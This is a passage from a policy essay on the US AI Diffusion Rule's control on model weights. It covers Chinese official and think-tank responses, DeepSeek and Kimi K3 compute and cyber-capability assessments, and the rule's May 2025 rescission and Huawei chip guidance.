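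CCID Think Tank's translation probably mattered more inside the government. CCID addressed it to ministry leaders and sent it to ministry departments, local industry authorities, research bodies and trade associations. The translator, Cao Zhichao, shortened the rule considerably. He kept the statement about American technological leadership, the 12-month lag and the exemption for open-weight models. But he left out BIS's main reasons for the exemption and two passages in which BIS explained that people around the world could keep using advanced models through apps and APIs.

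An official who read only this version would have seen the best evidence for the monopoly argument but not some of the best evidence against it. There is no sign that Cao did this deliberately, and his introduction does not accuse Washington of anything. He also cut BIS's description of model weights as "valuable intellectual property", which critics could have used, and kept its warning that weights could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

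### What BIS meant by leadership

BIS wrote that national security "requires that the United States maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry". It took the principle from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers and ties national security to American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. By this definition, protecting an American lead is a security measure even when no weapon is imminent, which supports MOFCOM's complaint that the US had stretched the concept of security.

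The same statement weakens the charge of concealment, because BIS published its interest in leadership in the US government's official journal. The White House also openly justified the rule as a way to strengthen the American economy as well as national security, according to TechNewsWorld's *Biden Bashed Over AI Diffusion Policy*. Safety was one of several stated aims, so critics can cite the administration's public statements to show that it wanted an American advantage.

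American commentators also saw several purposes in the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, called it an ambitious piece of "economic and technological policymaking". Four months later, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule tried to balance controlling advanced technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with other countries.

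BIS repeatedly used leadership as an argument for letting more technology leave the United States. It concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad, and store their models there, to serve approved foreign customers well. It also cited leadership as a reason to delay the date by which companies had to comply and to make exceptions to the licence requirement.

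BIS therefore seems to have wanted American companies to supply the world with AI services while they and a limited group of trusted companies kept control of the underlying models. It is fair to say that Washington wanted to keep frontier models to itself if that means possession of the weights, but not if it means stopping foreigners from using the models.

### How far behind other countries would be

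BIS set the chip allotments for approved operators in the middle group about 12 months behind the frontier, which by a rough estimate left each company with little more than a third of the frontier's computing power. If BIS applied the lag exactly, the allotment for the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 120,000 H100 chips, equals the frontier cluster it expected in the first quarter of 2025. An approved company could have only 40,000 at the start of 2025, or a third as many. For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives an allotment of 100,000 and a frontier cluster of 270,000, or 37 per cent.

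Countries without approved operators would have fallen further behind, because their national cap of about 50,000 H100s did not grow from year to year. On the same assumption, the cap is less than a fifth of one frontier cluster at the end of 2025. BIS said that buyers under the cap could "develop any AI models short of the frontier", and enjoy the economic benefits without creating the most serious threats to the United States.

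The premise about computing power is therefore correct, and BIS stated it openly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise describes the objective as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind. But a one-year lag is a head start rather than a monopoly, which would require that others never catch up or do so too late to compete. BIS wanted the time to study each generation of models and prepare safeguards, and American companies could have used the same year to win customers. One cannot tell from the length of the lag which purpose mattered more.

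The control on weights had no timetable, so a closed model above the threshold did not become free to export after 12 months. It stayed under control until somebody published an open model strong enough to raise the threshold past it, or until BIS changed the rule. BIS spoke of "staged" diffusion, but the next stage depended on open-weight developers whom BIS did not direct. If they had stopped publishing, the restriction could have lasted indefinitely. On this point the rule fits the monopoly reading better than the 12-month figure suggests.

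### Why the rule does not fit a monopoly for American companies

Under the exemption for partner countries, a French or South Korean company could buy as many advanced chips as it could afford, train a frontier model, keep the weights private and compete with American developers. A government that wanted a monopoly for its own companies would have been very unlikely to allow this. The exemption did less to spread weights that American companies already had, because it allowed a developer to send them to a company in a partner country but did not require it to share them. BIS observed that developers held their best weights closely.

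BIS chose the partners because their governments had taken steps to stop the diversion of technology and because their business environments would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy goals they shared with Washington. The first requirement follows from a concern about theft, but the second is political and fits the idea of a lead for an American bloc very well. Swanson (2025) likewise reported in the New York Times article *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* that the administration wanted the United States and its allies to control a technology that it expected to transform the world.

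Political closeness was not enough. Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO and support American security policy, but BIS left them in the middle group. CSIS suggests that Washington also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement resembled its own. BIS may have left Switzerland, which has strong institutions, in the middle group because of its neutrality.

The exemption for open weights is harder to reconcile with any plan to hoard frontier models. Any developer, American or foreign, could publish a model of any size, and people in China could download it like anyone else. Critics can answer that Washington gave up little by allowing this in January 2025. BIS judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their better algorithms secret. It also said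 only that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Still, an administration intent on monopoly would have had good reason to restrict open models before they caught up.

The rule did not reserve the benefits of frontier AI for rich countries, because a hospital in Kenya or a software company in Vietnam could use an American frontier model over the internet without holding its weights. Critics could fairly object that the rule left these users dependent on the developer, which could raise its prices, change the model or close their accounts.

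### The American defence

Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, defended the rule in a podcast recorded two days after its release. *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) covered both the weight control and the caps on chips. Heim pointed out that no publicly known model had yet reached the weight control's threshold. He said that people could still use AI capabilities everywhere, and that the question was who held "ultimate authority" over the chips.

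That is a good answer to the claim that the rule cut countries off from AI. But it also supports much of the complaint about control, since the rule was meant to keep that authority with American companies and others that Washington trusted. Heim said he would trust Microsoft to run a data centre in the United Arab Emirates more than a local operator, and that favouring large American cloud companies was clearly in the American interest. He also accepted that the rule took something away from countries that would receive computing power as a service instead of owning the chips.

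Heim and Egan added that the caps would affect few buyers, because most countries had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips and small orders needed no licence. Heim and Egan also preferred published conditions to the private bargaining that preceded earlier deals, such as Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42.

In the best reply to the point about numbers, CSIS argues that telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". Some countries were also seriously trying. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which would have made the country one of the world's largest data centre markets. But Malaysia's case also supports BIS's worry about China, because CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity.

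Egan agreed that perceptions mattered and said other governments were hearing from Washington that "we get to determine the future of AI". Heim thought the most favoured group was too rigid and wanted Washington to publish conditions under which other countries could join. The lack of a clear route into the group is hard to reconcile with a defence based purely on security. If theft were the only danger, a country that could prove its data centres and export controls were good enough should have been able to qualify.

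Heim also identified a gap in the security case. Developers trained and ran most frontier models inside the United States, where hackers could try to steal the weights, but as far as he knew no American rule required them to meet comparable security standards at home. He explained the gap simply by the fact that BIS regulates exports, and moving chips or weights within the United States is not an export. Without that explanation, the gap might suggest that BIS cared more about foreigners holding weights than about thieves taking them. Heim wanted the government to secure domestic data centres as well.

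Protecting weights also had commercial value. Egan described the security terms as a way to protect valuable intellectual property when chips went abroad. Securing a data centre can keep a model from both terrorists and business rivals, so a company's commercial interest in security does not prove that the terrorist threat is an excuse. To show that safety was merely a cover, the Chinese texts would need evidence from inside the administration, such as officials discussing a danger they did not believe in, and they offer none.

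Some American critics doubted that the rule would preserve a US lead. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that it would reduce demand for American-designed chips and encourage countries to build computing systems without them. If that forecast was right, Washington misjudged the rule's effects, but it could still have had any of the motives that Chinese writers proposed.

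Of the rule's possible aims, denying frontier models to China needs the least inference. BIS said it wanted to reduce the risk of countries of concern obtaining the most advanced models, and Du told Caixin's readers on 15 January that the rule was clearly aimed at countries such as China. Zhang and Li therefore had good grounds to write of containment. But Egan, who broadly supported the rule, did not expect it to make a substantial difference to China's efforts to catch up.

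## DeepSeek and the objection to a compute threshold, January to April 2025

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this approach four months earlier. Anyone could download R1's weights, and DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that DeepSeek charged about 4 per cent of OpenAI's price for access over the internet. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent.

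In an essay shared widely in the industry, a Chinese engineer argued that nobody could now stop advanced AI from spreading. The essay was about chip controls, but R1 is also grounds for two objections to the control on weights. If a developer can build a capable model with far fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold won't cover it. And guarding the weights of a closed model achieves little once somebody else publishes the weights of an equally good one.

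### The training compute of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and gave the figures needed for an estimate in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula from the rule then gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

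That is about a thirtieth of 10^26 and a third of 10^25, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, but DeepSeek's hardware sets an upper limit on the total. The company reported 2.788 million hours of training on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. An H800 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If every chip had run at that speed the whole time, the total would have been about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and real training runs are much slower. V3 was therefore well below the threshold unless DeepSeek misreported its training by a wide margin.

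BIS also counted training after the main run, so R1's total was higher than V3's. But R1 would have reached 10^26 operations only if the extra training had used about 29 times as many operations as V3's training. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, thought the extra training had probably cost very little.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at 5.6 million dollars, and much of the American debate was about whether this figure was misleading. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that the figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek itself had said that it excluded earlier research. These exclusions matter for comparing companies' budgets but not for the threshold, because BIS counted only the operations that went into the model itself.

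### What the threshold missed

V3 needed few operations mainly because DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into many small parts, or experts, and uses a routing step to pick a few of them for each token. If training had used all 671 billion weights for every token, it would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 18 times as many. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. Those two techniques save time and money but don't reduce the number of operations, so they would not have affected V3's position under the rule.

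DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, on a range of standard tests. V3 did better than some rivals in mathematics but worse on factual questions in English.

BIS had set the threshold for the next generation of models, so this does not show that it had already failed. But V3 casts doubt on the assumption that the next generation would need 10^26 operations. A model with 37 billion active weights would reach that number only after about 450 trillion tokens. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited an estimate that the world's stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens. A developer could exceed that supply by repeating data or generating more, but a model with as many active weights as V3 could improve a great deal and stay outside the control.

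Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, raised a related problem with regulations based on training compute. Models like o1 and R1 give better answers by doing more calculation when someone asks a question. The rule did not count that calculation, but it did count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, in which the developer rewards successful attempts. Caputo's criticism therefore applied less to this rule than to one that counted only the main training run.

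### The rebuttal to Amodei

In late January, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls even more important. Amodei had inside knowledge, and he also had a commercial interest in the question because his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models.

Amodei argues from two trends. Models improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls, by his guess, about fourfold a year. He judged V3 somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year, a difference equivalent to halving the training budget. A year of ordinary progress would therefore produce a model like V3 for about an eighth of what those models had cost. By this reckoning, DeepSeek was at best on the trend and had come close to American models seven to ten months older.

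Amodei then argued that companies spend what they save on building better models, so an efficient method is worth most to whoever has the most chips. Goujon and colleagues likewise called better algorithms a complement to computing power, not a replacement for it. Amodei expected that building AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such models, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to improve AI. He added that the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian governments, and that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine.

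This was an open argument for keeping the most powerful models in American and allied hands, which Chinese critics had accused Washington of wanting. But it came from a company executive, so it is not evidence of what BIS officials intended.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* gives the Chinese engineer's reply in English. The newsletter's writer, who works on policy, belonged to WeChat groups where leading Chinese engineers, product managers and investors discussed AI. Many of them thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts. One complained that American executives were now choosing political sides, and another wrote that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter".

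The engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek had not performed a miracle. The engineer wrote that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached the same level in 2024 or 2025, and that DeepSeek had got there first by making excellent use of known techniques. It had not invented new mathematics or a new framework for AI.

The engineer accepted that the controls made good chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs, but expected capital markets, complicated supply chains and Chinese hardware to defeat any blockade in the longer term. The essay likened AI to energy, semiconductors and cloud computing, industries in which many countries compete, and not to nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States would not monopolise AI, China would not be shut out, and Europe, Japan and India would also take part.

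Semiconductors are a poor example for this purpose. Goujon and colleagues judged that American controls had effectively stopped China from making chips with the most advanced lithography machines, although Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with older ones. The engineer also did not say how long the "short term" would last. If it lasted five years, Amodei's argument about a decisive lead could still hold.

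Both writers treated DeepSeek as an expected result but disagreed about whether a large advantage in chips would last long enough to matter, which R1 could not settle. According to Goujon and colleagues, DeepSeek itself had said that restricted access to chips was a significant obstacle, which counts against any claim that efficiency had made the controls irrelevant.

Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around a billion dollars. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which by the estimate above each performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, 50,000 H800s would reach 10^26 operations in a little over two months. In practice, a run of that size would have taken DeepSeek considerably longer, because the reported stock included H20s, which are slower for training, and the company also needed chips for research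 and for its customers.

American analysts were similarly divided. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls instead.

### A threshold that could rise but not fall

Neither Amodei nor the engineer mentioned the weight control or its threshold. Amodei's reasoning supports chip controls, but it undermines the case for using a fixed number of operations to measure danger.

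If developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 will eventually take no more operations than V3 did. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold improvement each year, that would happen in about two and a half years, by the middle of 2027. This is probably too fast, because his figure was a rough guess about cost and seems to include better hardware, which makes operations cheaper without reducing their number. Amodei also cited an older estimate of 1.68-fold a year for algorithms alone, and at that rate it would take about six and a half years.

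The rule allowed the compute threshold to rise when open models improved, but it had no mechanism for lowering it. This design makes sense if the purpose was to control only models ahead of what everyone else had, but is less suited to containing a particular danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. As training methods improved, developers could build an equally dangerous model with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to cover it.

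The design therefore fits the aim of protecting a lead somewhat better than that of containing a fixed danger. But a compute threshold was also more practical than a test of dangerous capabilities, which would have been harder to write into a control list and would have left exporters less certain about what was covered.

### How much a control on weights could delay

The engineer argued that diffusion is irreversible because researchers publish papers and code and copy each other's engineering. For the same reason, the engineer thought DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, without any data from OpenAI. If that is right, protecting OpenAI's weights would not have stopped DeepSeek. But R1 is not evidence that weights are impossible to protect, because DeepSeek trained its own model instead of stealing one.

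Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model that helps to separate these points. An attacker who lacks a model may get an adequate substitute by theft, by independent development, through somebody else's open release or in other ways. Commey gives each route a constant rate λ, the chance per year of success. The rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum:

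expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose theft has a rate of 0.5 a year and all other routes combined have the same rate. The expected wait is one year, and perfect security against theft would double it to two. If more frequent open releases raise the rate of the other routes to 2 a year, the expected wait is about 21 weeks with theft and 26 without it, so perfect security adds only about five weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why frequent open releases reduce the value of guarding closed weights without making it useless.

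Commey also distinguishes between attackers. A state agency usually has several ways to get a substitute for a model, whereas a small group with few resources may have none, and an open release could give it almost the whole benefit of the model at once. BIS worried about both kinds of attacker. R1 suggests that for terrorists, open releases, which BIS had not restricted, could be a larger problem than theft.

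Developers can also acquire a model's capabilities through its ordinary service by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. Someone in the WeChat groups cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found signs of heavy distillation in most leading models, apart from Claude and Gemini. An intellectual property lawyer in the groups argued that substantial copying under copyright law would be very hard to prove if the developer had used only a model's outputs, and not its weights, code or private training data.

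In a later post on American leadership in AI, Anthropic named large-scale distillation as one reason Chinese laboratories had stayed close to American ones, along with their talent and loopholes in the chip controls. If Anthropic is right, the weight control targeted the wrong way of acquiring a model's capabilities. The security terms dealt with attempts to extract a model from approved foreign data centres, but a developer abroad could still use an API to collect answers from models running in the United States.

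### Which open releases would have loosened the control

The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so a strong open release could in principle let American companies export more of their weights. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a scale that would "float upwards". But BIS measured a model's strength by the number of operations used to train it, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

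DeepSeek's releases would not have moved the threshold, because V3's training compute was far below the threshold's minimum of 10^26 operations. The table compares V3 with two hypothetical open models that would take more compute to match.

| Operations needed to match the best open model | Resulting threshold | A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 (V3) | 10^26 | Controlled |
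| 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | Exempt |

In the first case, the closed model would remain subject to export controls even if V3 performed just as well. That contradicts BIS's reason for the exemption, which was that nobody would bother to steal such a model. Publishing efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, might have slowed the rise of the threshold, since matching each new open model would take fewer operations.

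A large open model from any country could still have loosened the control a great deal. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, American companies could have sent closed models trained with less compute than that anywhere, including China, without a licence under 4E091. The United States would have let foreign developers, and governments such as China's that could allow or block publication, partly decide the reach of its own export control.

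### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, first as a service and later for download. Moonshot published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, one of the dangers BIS had named. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the open model most capable of cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious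 outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

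The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attack, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so an ordinary customer would have found a smaller gap. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the gap between open and closed models in this field as real but narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British government analysis which found that the gap had shrunk during the year.

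These results support the engineer's prediction that the United States would not keep advanced AI to itself. A Chinese company had published a model that could sometimes break into a weak network unaided, and no American control on closed weights could have prevented its publication. The results also support Amodei's claim that efficient Chinese developers would not erase the American lead, because the leading closed models were much better at the most harmful tasks.

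Chips still limit who can use a published model. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, so just holding it in memory takes about 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A government or a large company can easily rent that many, but few individuals can afford to run them for long.

Kimi K3's size is not enough to tell whether it crossed the compute threshold. If it used all its weights on every token, it would reach 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion tokens. If it used the same share of its weights as V3, it would need about 108 trillion. The 4E091 entry was still in the regulations that July. If K3 used V3's share and was trained on fewer than 108 trillion tokens, the strongest open model that the two governments had tested for cyberattacks would have fallen below the threshold BIS set for dangerous closed models.

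## Chinese readings of the decision to drop the rule, May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Chinese officials had condemned the rule in January, but they did not welcome the decision to drop it. In the same press release, BIS warned companies everywhere about Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and in the following weeks Chinese officials commented mostly on that warning.

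### What Washington announced

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Guo Jiakun had made a similar point about tiers in January. The announcement did not mention model weights or say whether BIS was still worried about the dangers it had described four months earlier.

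BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. It planned to publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule, and later a replacement, but gave no dates. The older chip controls stayed in force and still covered more than 40 countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese companies therefore gained no easier access to Nvidia's best chips.

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. The one that angered Beijing relied on General Prohibition 10, a provision of US export law that bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item they know is connected to an export violation. BIS presumed that Chinese companies had probably used American technology without a required licence to develop or make their advanced chips, so anyone who used those chips might also be breaking the law. The law firm Freshfields concluded that companies effectively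 needed a licence for any use of them.

Another document, on American chips used to train Chinese AI models, emphasised existing "catch-all" controls, as the law firm Reed Smith (2025) explained. Under these controls, an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item because of what the exporter knows about its use. This document came closest in the package to replacing the weight control. However, 4E091 was based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of the model's purpose, while the catch-all controls depend on the purpose and the customer. They also gave BIS no general control over finished weights.

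The remaining document was about diversion, in which a buyer secretly passes chips on to China. According to the China Academy (2025), an English-language Chinese commentary site, the document listed 11 warning signs and seven due diligence steps for chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies.

BIS soon changed its press release. The first version announced guidance that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". In the revised version, which Akin Gump noted on 16 May, BIS said only that it was alerting industry to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

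### CICIR's analysis

The most detailed Chinese explanation of the decision came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large Beijing think tank that provides analysis to China's leaders and also publishes articles for the public. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (Bishop, 2025) describes CICIR as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its researchers are therefore closer to the government than most of the commentators whom newspapers quoted in January, but its public articles are not statements of policy.

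CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute published the article on WeChat, and it was circulating by 15 May. CICIR (2025) attributed the rule's fall to an argument among Americans. In this account, the Trump administration and technology companies led by Nvidia accepted that the rule could help stop AI from reaching China, but they thought it would burden American companies with regulation, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards the Chinese camp. The researchers followed the debate through months of reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and others, and saw opinion in Washington move from amending the rule to abolishing it.

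Most of this agrees with the reasons BIS gave. But China Daily's *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025), an editorial of 14 May, dismissed the official reasons as "only excuses" for overcoming companies' opposition to the new restrictions. The editorial is hard to follow on this point, because it had just called the rule discriminatory and damaging to the industry, and noted that some American allies opposed it. CICIR's explanation is more convincing, because Nvidia and Oracle had been making the same complaints publicly since January.

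CICIR then argued that American policy had two aims. The first, *kaiyuan*, was to spread American AI technology as widely as possible. The second, *jieliu*, was to block the spread of China's AI technology and its influence over how the world discusses and governs AI. The result would be a "de-Sinicized" global AI ecosystem, with no place for Chinese technology, in which the United States kept its dominant position. The two terms are a pun on a Chinese idiom that means to find new sources of income and spend less. CICIR replaced the second half with a word that sounds the same but means to cut off a flow. Bishop's translation renders the terms as "open source" and "diversion", which is confusing because CICIR was not writing about open-source software or smuggled chips.

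American statements and deals that month support the first half of this argument. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with trusted countries, and the press release ended with a pledge to "maintain global AI dominance". In the same weeks, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to The China Academy, the plan called for 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at first and hundreds of thousands over five years. The abandoned rule would have capped Saudi Arabia at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, so a purchase on that scale would have required separate approval for the operator.

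The Ascend guidance supports the second half, although the United States could discourage companies from buying Chinese chips much more easily than stop them from downloading Chinese models. Bishop thought American officials had changed course partly because of DeepSeek. China now had an excellent open model to offer the world for free, but could not make enough chips even for its own market. On this view, the United States had good reason to sell chips widely while that shortage lasted.

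The China Academy reached a conclusion similar to CICIR's and asked why Washington should not "drop the pretense" and target China directly. It argued that BIS was moving from controls based on a chip's performance to controls based on its country of origin. This fairly describes the Ascend guidance but overstates the wider change, because BIS kept the performance limits that determined which American chips needed a licence. The China Academy acknowledged this in the same article.

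This complaint differed from the one in January, that safety was a cover story for American dominance, because the Trump administration promised dominance openly. Lu and Cai likewise described American AI policy under Trump as "de-ethicised" and centred on national security. But the Trump administration's openness is poor evidence about the Biden administration's motives.

CICIR also expected the guidance to set the tone for the promised replacement rule, and predicted that under Trump, export controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen". The administration contradicted that prediction within seven months. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire, who opposed the change, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip that the United States had ever approved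 for China. It calculates about as fast as an H100, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 at which the diffusion rule required a licence.

CICIR's own argument could have led it to a different prediction, because if Washington wants the world to run on American chips, it has a reason to sell them in China too, where they compete with Huawei's. The idea that pressure keeps growing still persisted after the H200 decision. In August 2026, Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) introduced an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong with the claim that the pressure on Chinese technology had "only intensified" for almost a decade.

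CICIR incorrectly wrote that BIS had "formally" repealed the rule on 13 May, and The China Academy made the same mistake. BIS had announced that it intended to repeal the rule and had suspended enforcement, but the text, including 4E091, stayed in the regulations until November 2026. In principle, officials could have resumed enforcing it without writing a new rule. Global Times reported more accurately that the Commerce Department had "initiated a rescission".

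### The ministries and the Huawei warning

MOFCOM first responded in public on 15 May, at its regular press conference. A reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked about the Ascend chips but not about the diffusion rule. The spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused Washington of "unilateral coercion" and of restricting Chinese chips "under baseless pretexts" (MOFCOM 2025). She did not mention that the United States was giving up a rule her ministry had condemned in January.

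The next day, a Global Times reporter asked the Foreign Ministry a broader question, about the Ascend guidance and the warning about training Chinese models on American chips. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2025* (2025), Lin repeated the January charges about an overstretched idea of national security and long-arm jurisdiction. He accused the United States of maliciously suppressing China's "chips and AI industry", but did not discuss either document in detail.

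After BIS softened its press release, MOFCOM replied on 19 May that BIS had changed only the wording of the release and not the guidance itself (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). The distinction was fair, because the presumption that Chinese chips broke American rules remained in place.

The ministry also objected that Washington was trying to interfere with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. This complaint was stronger than most in January. The diffusion rule's caps had fallen mainly on other countries, and its weight control had covered only a narrow class of models. The new warning applied anywhere in the world, including to a data centre in Shanghai using Chinese-designed chips.

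MOFCOM then warned on 21 May that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to do so, could be breaking Chinese law. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) does not name the law, but Bishop's translation of the statement identifies it as the one on countering foreign sanctions. The warning was more specific than the ministry's promise of "necessary measures" in January.

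Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains how this could work. Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies and lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. Regulations from March 2025 also allow government departments to summon offenders and order them to change course. A foreign company in China that cancelled an order for Ascend chips because of the American guidance could face a claim under Chinese law, but going ahead with the order could expose it to penalties under American law. China's law has no procedure for exempting companies caught in this conflict.

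The threat was vague, however, because neither the law nor the regulations define what counts as helping to implement a foreign measure. A company can also always give a commercial reason for changing suppliers. Geopolitechs knew of only one public case under Article 12. A European customer had withheld almost 100 million yuan from a Chinese shipbuilder after the US Treasury put the builder on a sanctions list, and the lawsuit led the customer to get a Treasury licence and pay.

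The statement of 21 May also accused the United States of depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. Guo had made a similar accusation in January, when BIS was about to limit how many chips some 120 countries could buy. By May the United States had abandoned those limits. The guidance made Chinese chips riskier for these countries to use, but the two decisions together probably left most of them with better access to advanced chips than the January rule would have.

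MOFCOM soon said that the guidance seriously violated the truce that Chinese and American negotiators had reached in Geneva shortly before the announcement. On 2 June it listed several breaches, including the guidance, a halt to sales of chip design software and the cancellation of Chinese students' visas, according to Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025). It would have been awkward for the ministry to welcome the end of the diffusion rule while making this complaint.

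### The translation for the industry ministry

CCID Think Tank, which works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued its translation for the ministry's leaders and departments on 19 May, six days after the announcement. The document dealt with the diffusion rule itself and was much calmer than the ministries' argument about Huawei at the time. It also reached MOFCOM, which had led the public attack on the rule and hosts a copy on one of its websites, but it is not clear when.

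Cao Zhichao's introductory note is neutral in tone. It describes the rule's purpose as strengthening American control over advanced chips and AI models and creating an ecosystem that the United States and its allies can trust. It then lists the main provisions.

The translation is abridged but includes most of the American argument about misuse, from the intelligence agencies' warnings about weapons to why developers add safeguards to their chatbots. It also includes BIS's warning that someone with direct access to the weights might get step-by-step instructions for a weapon or build AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks.

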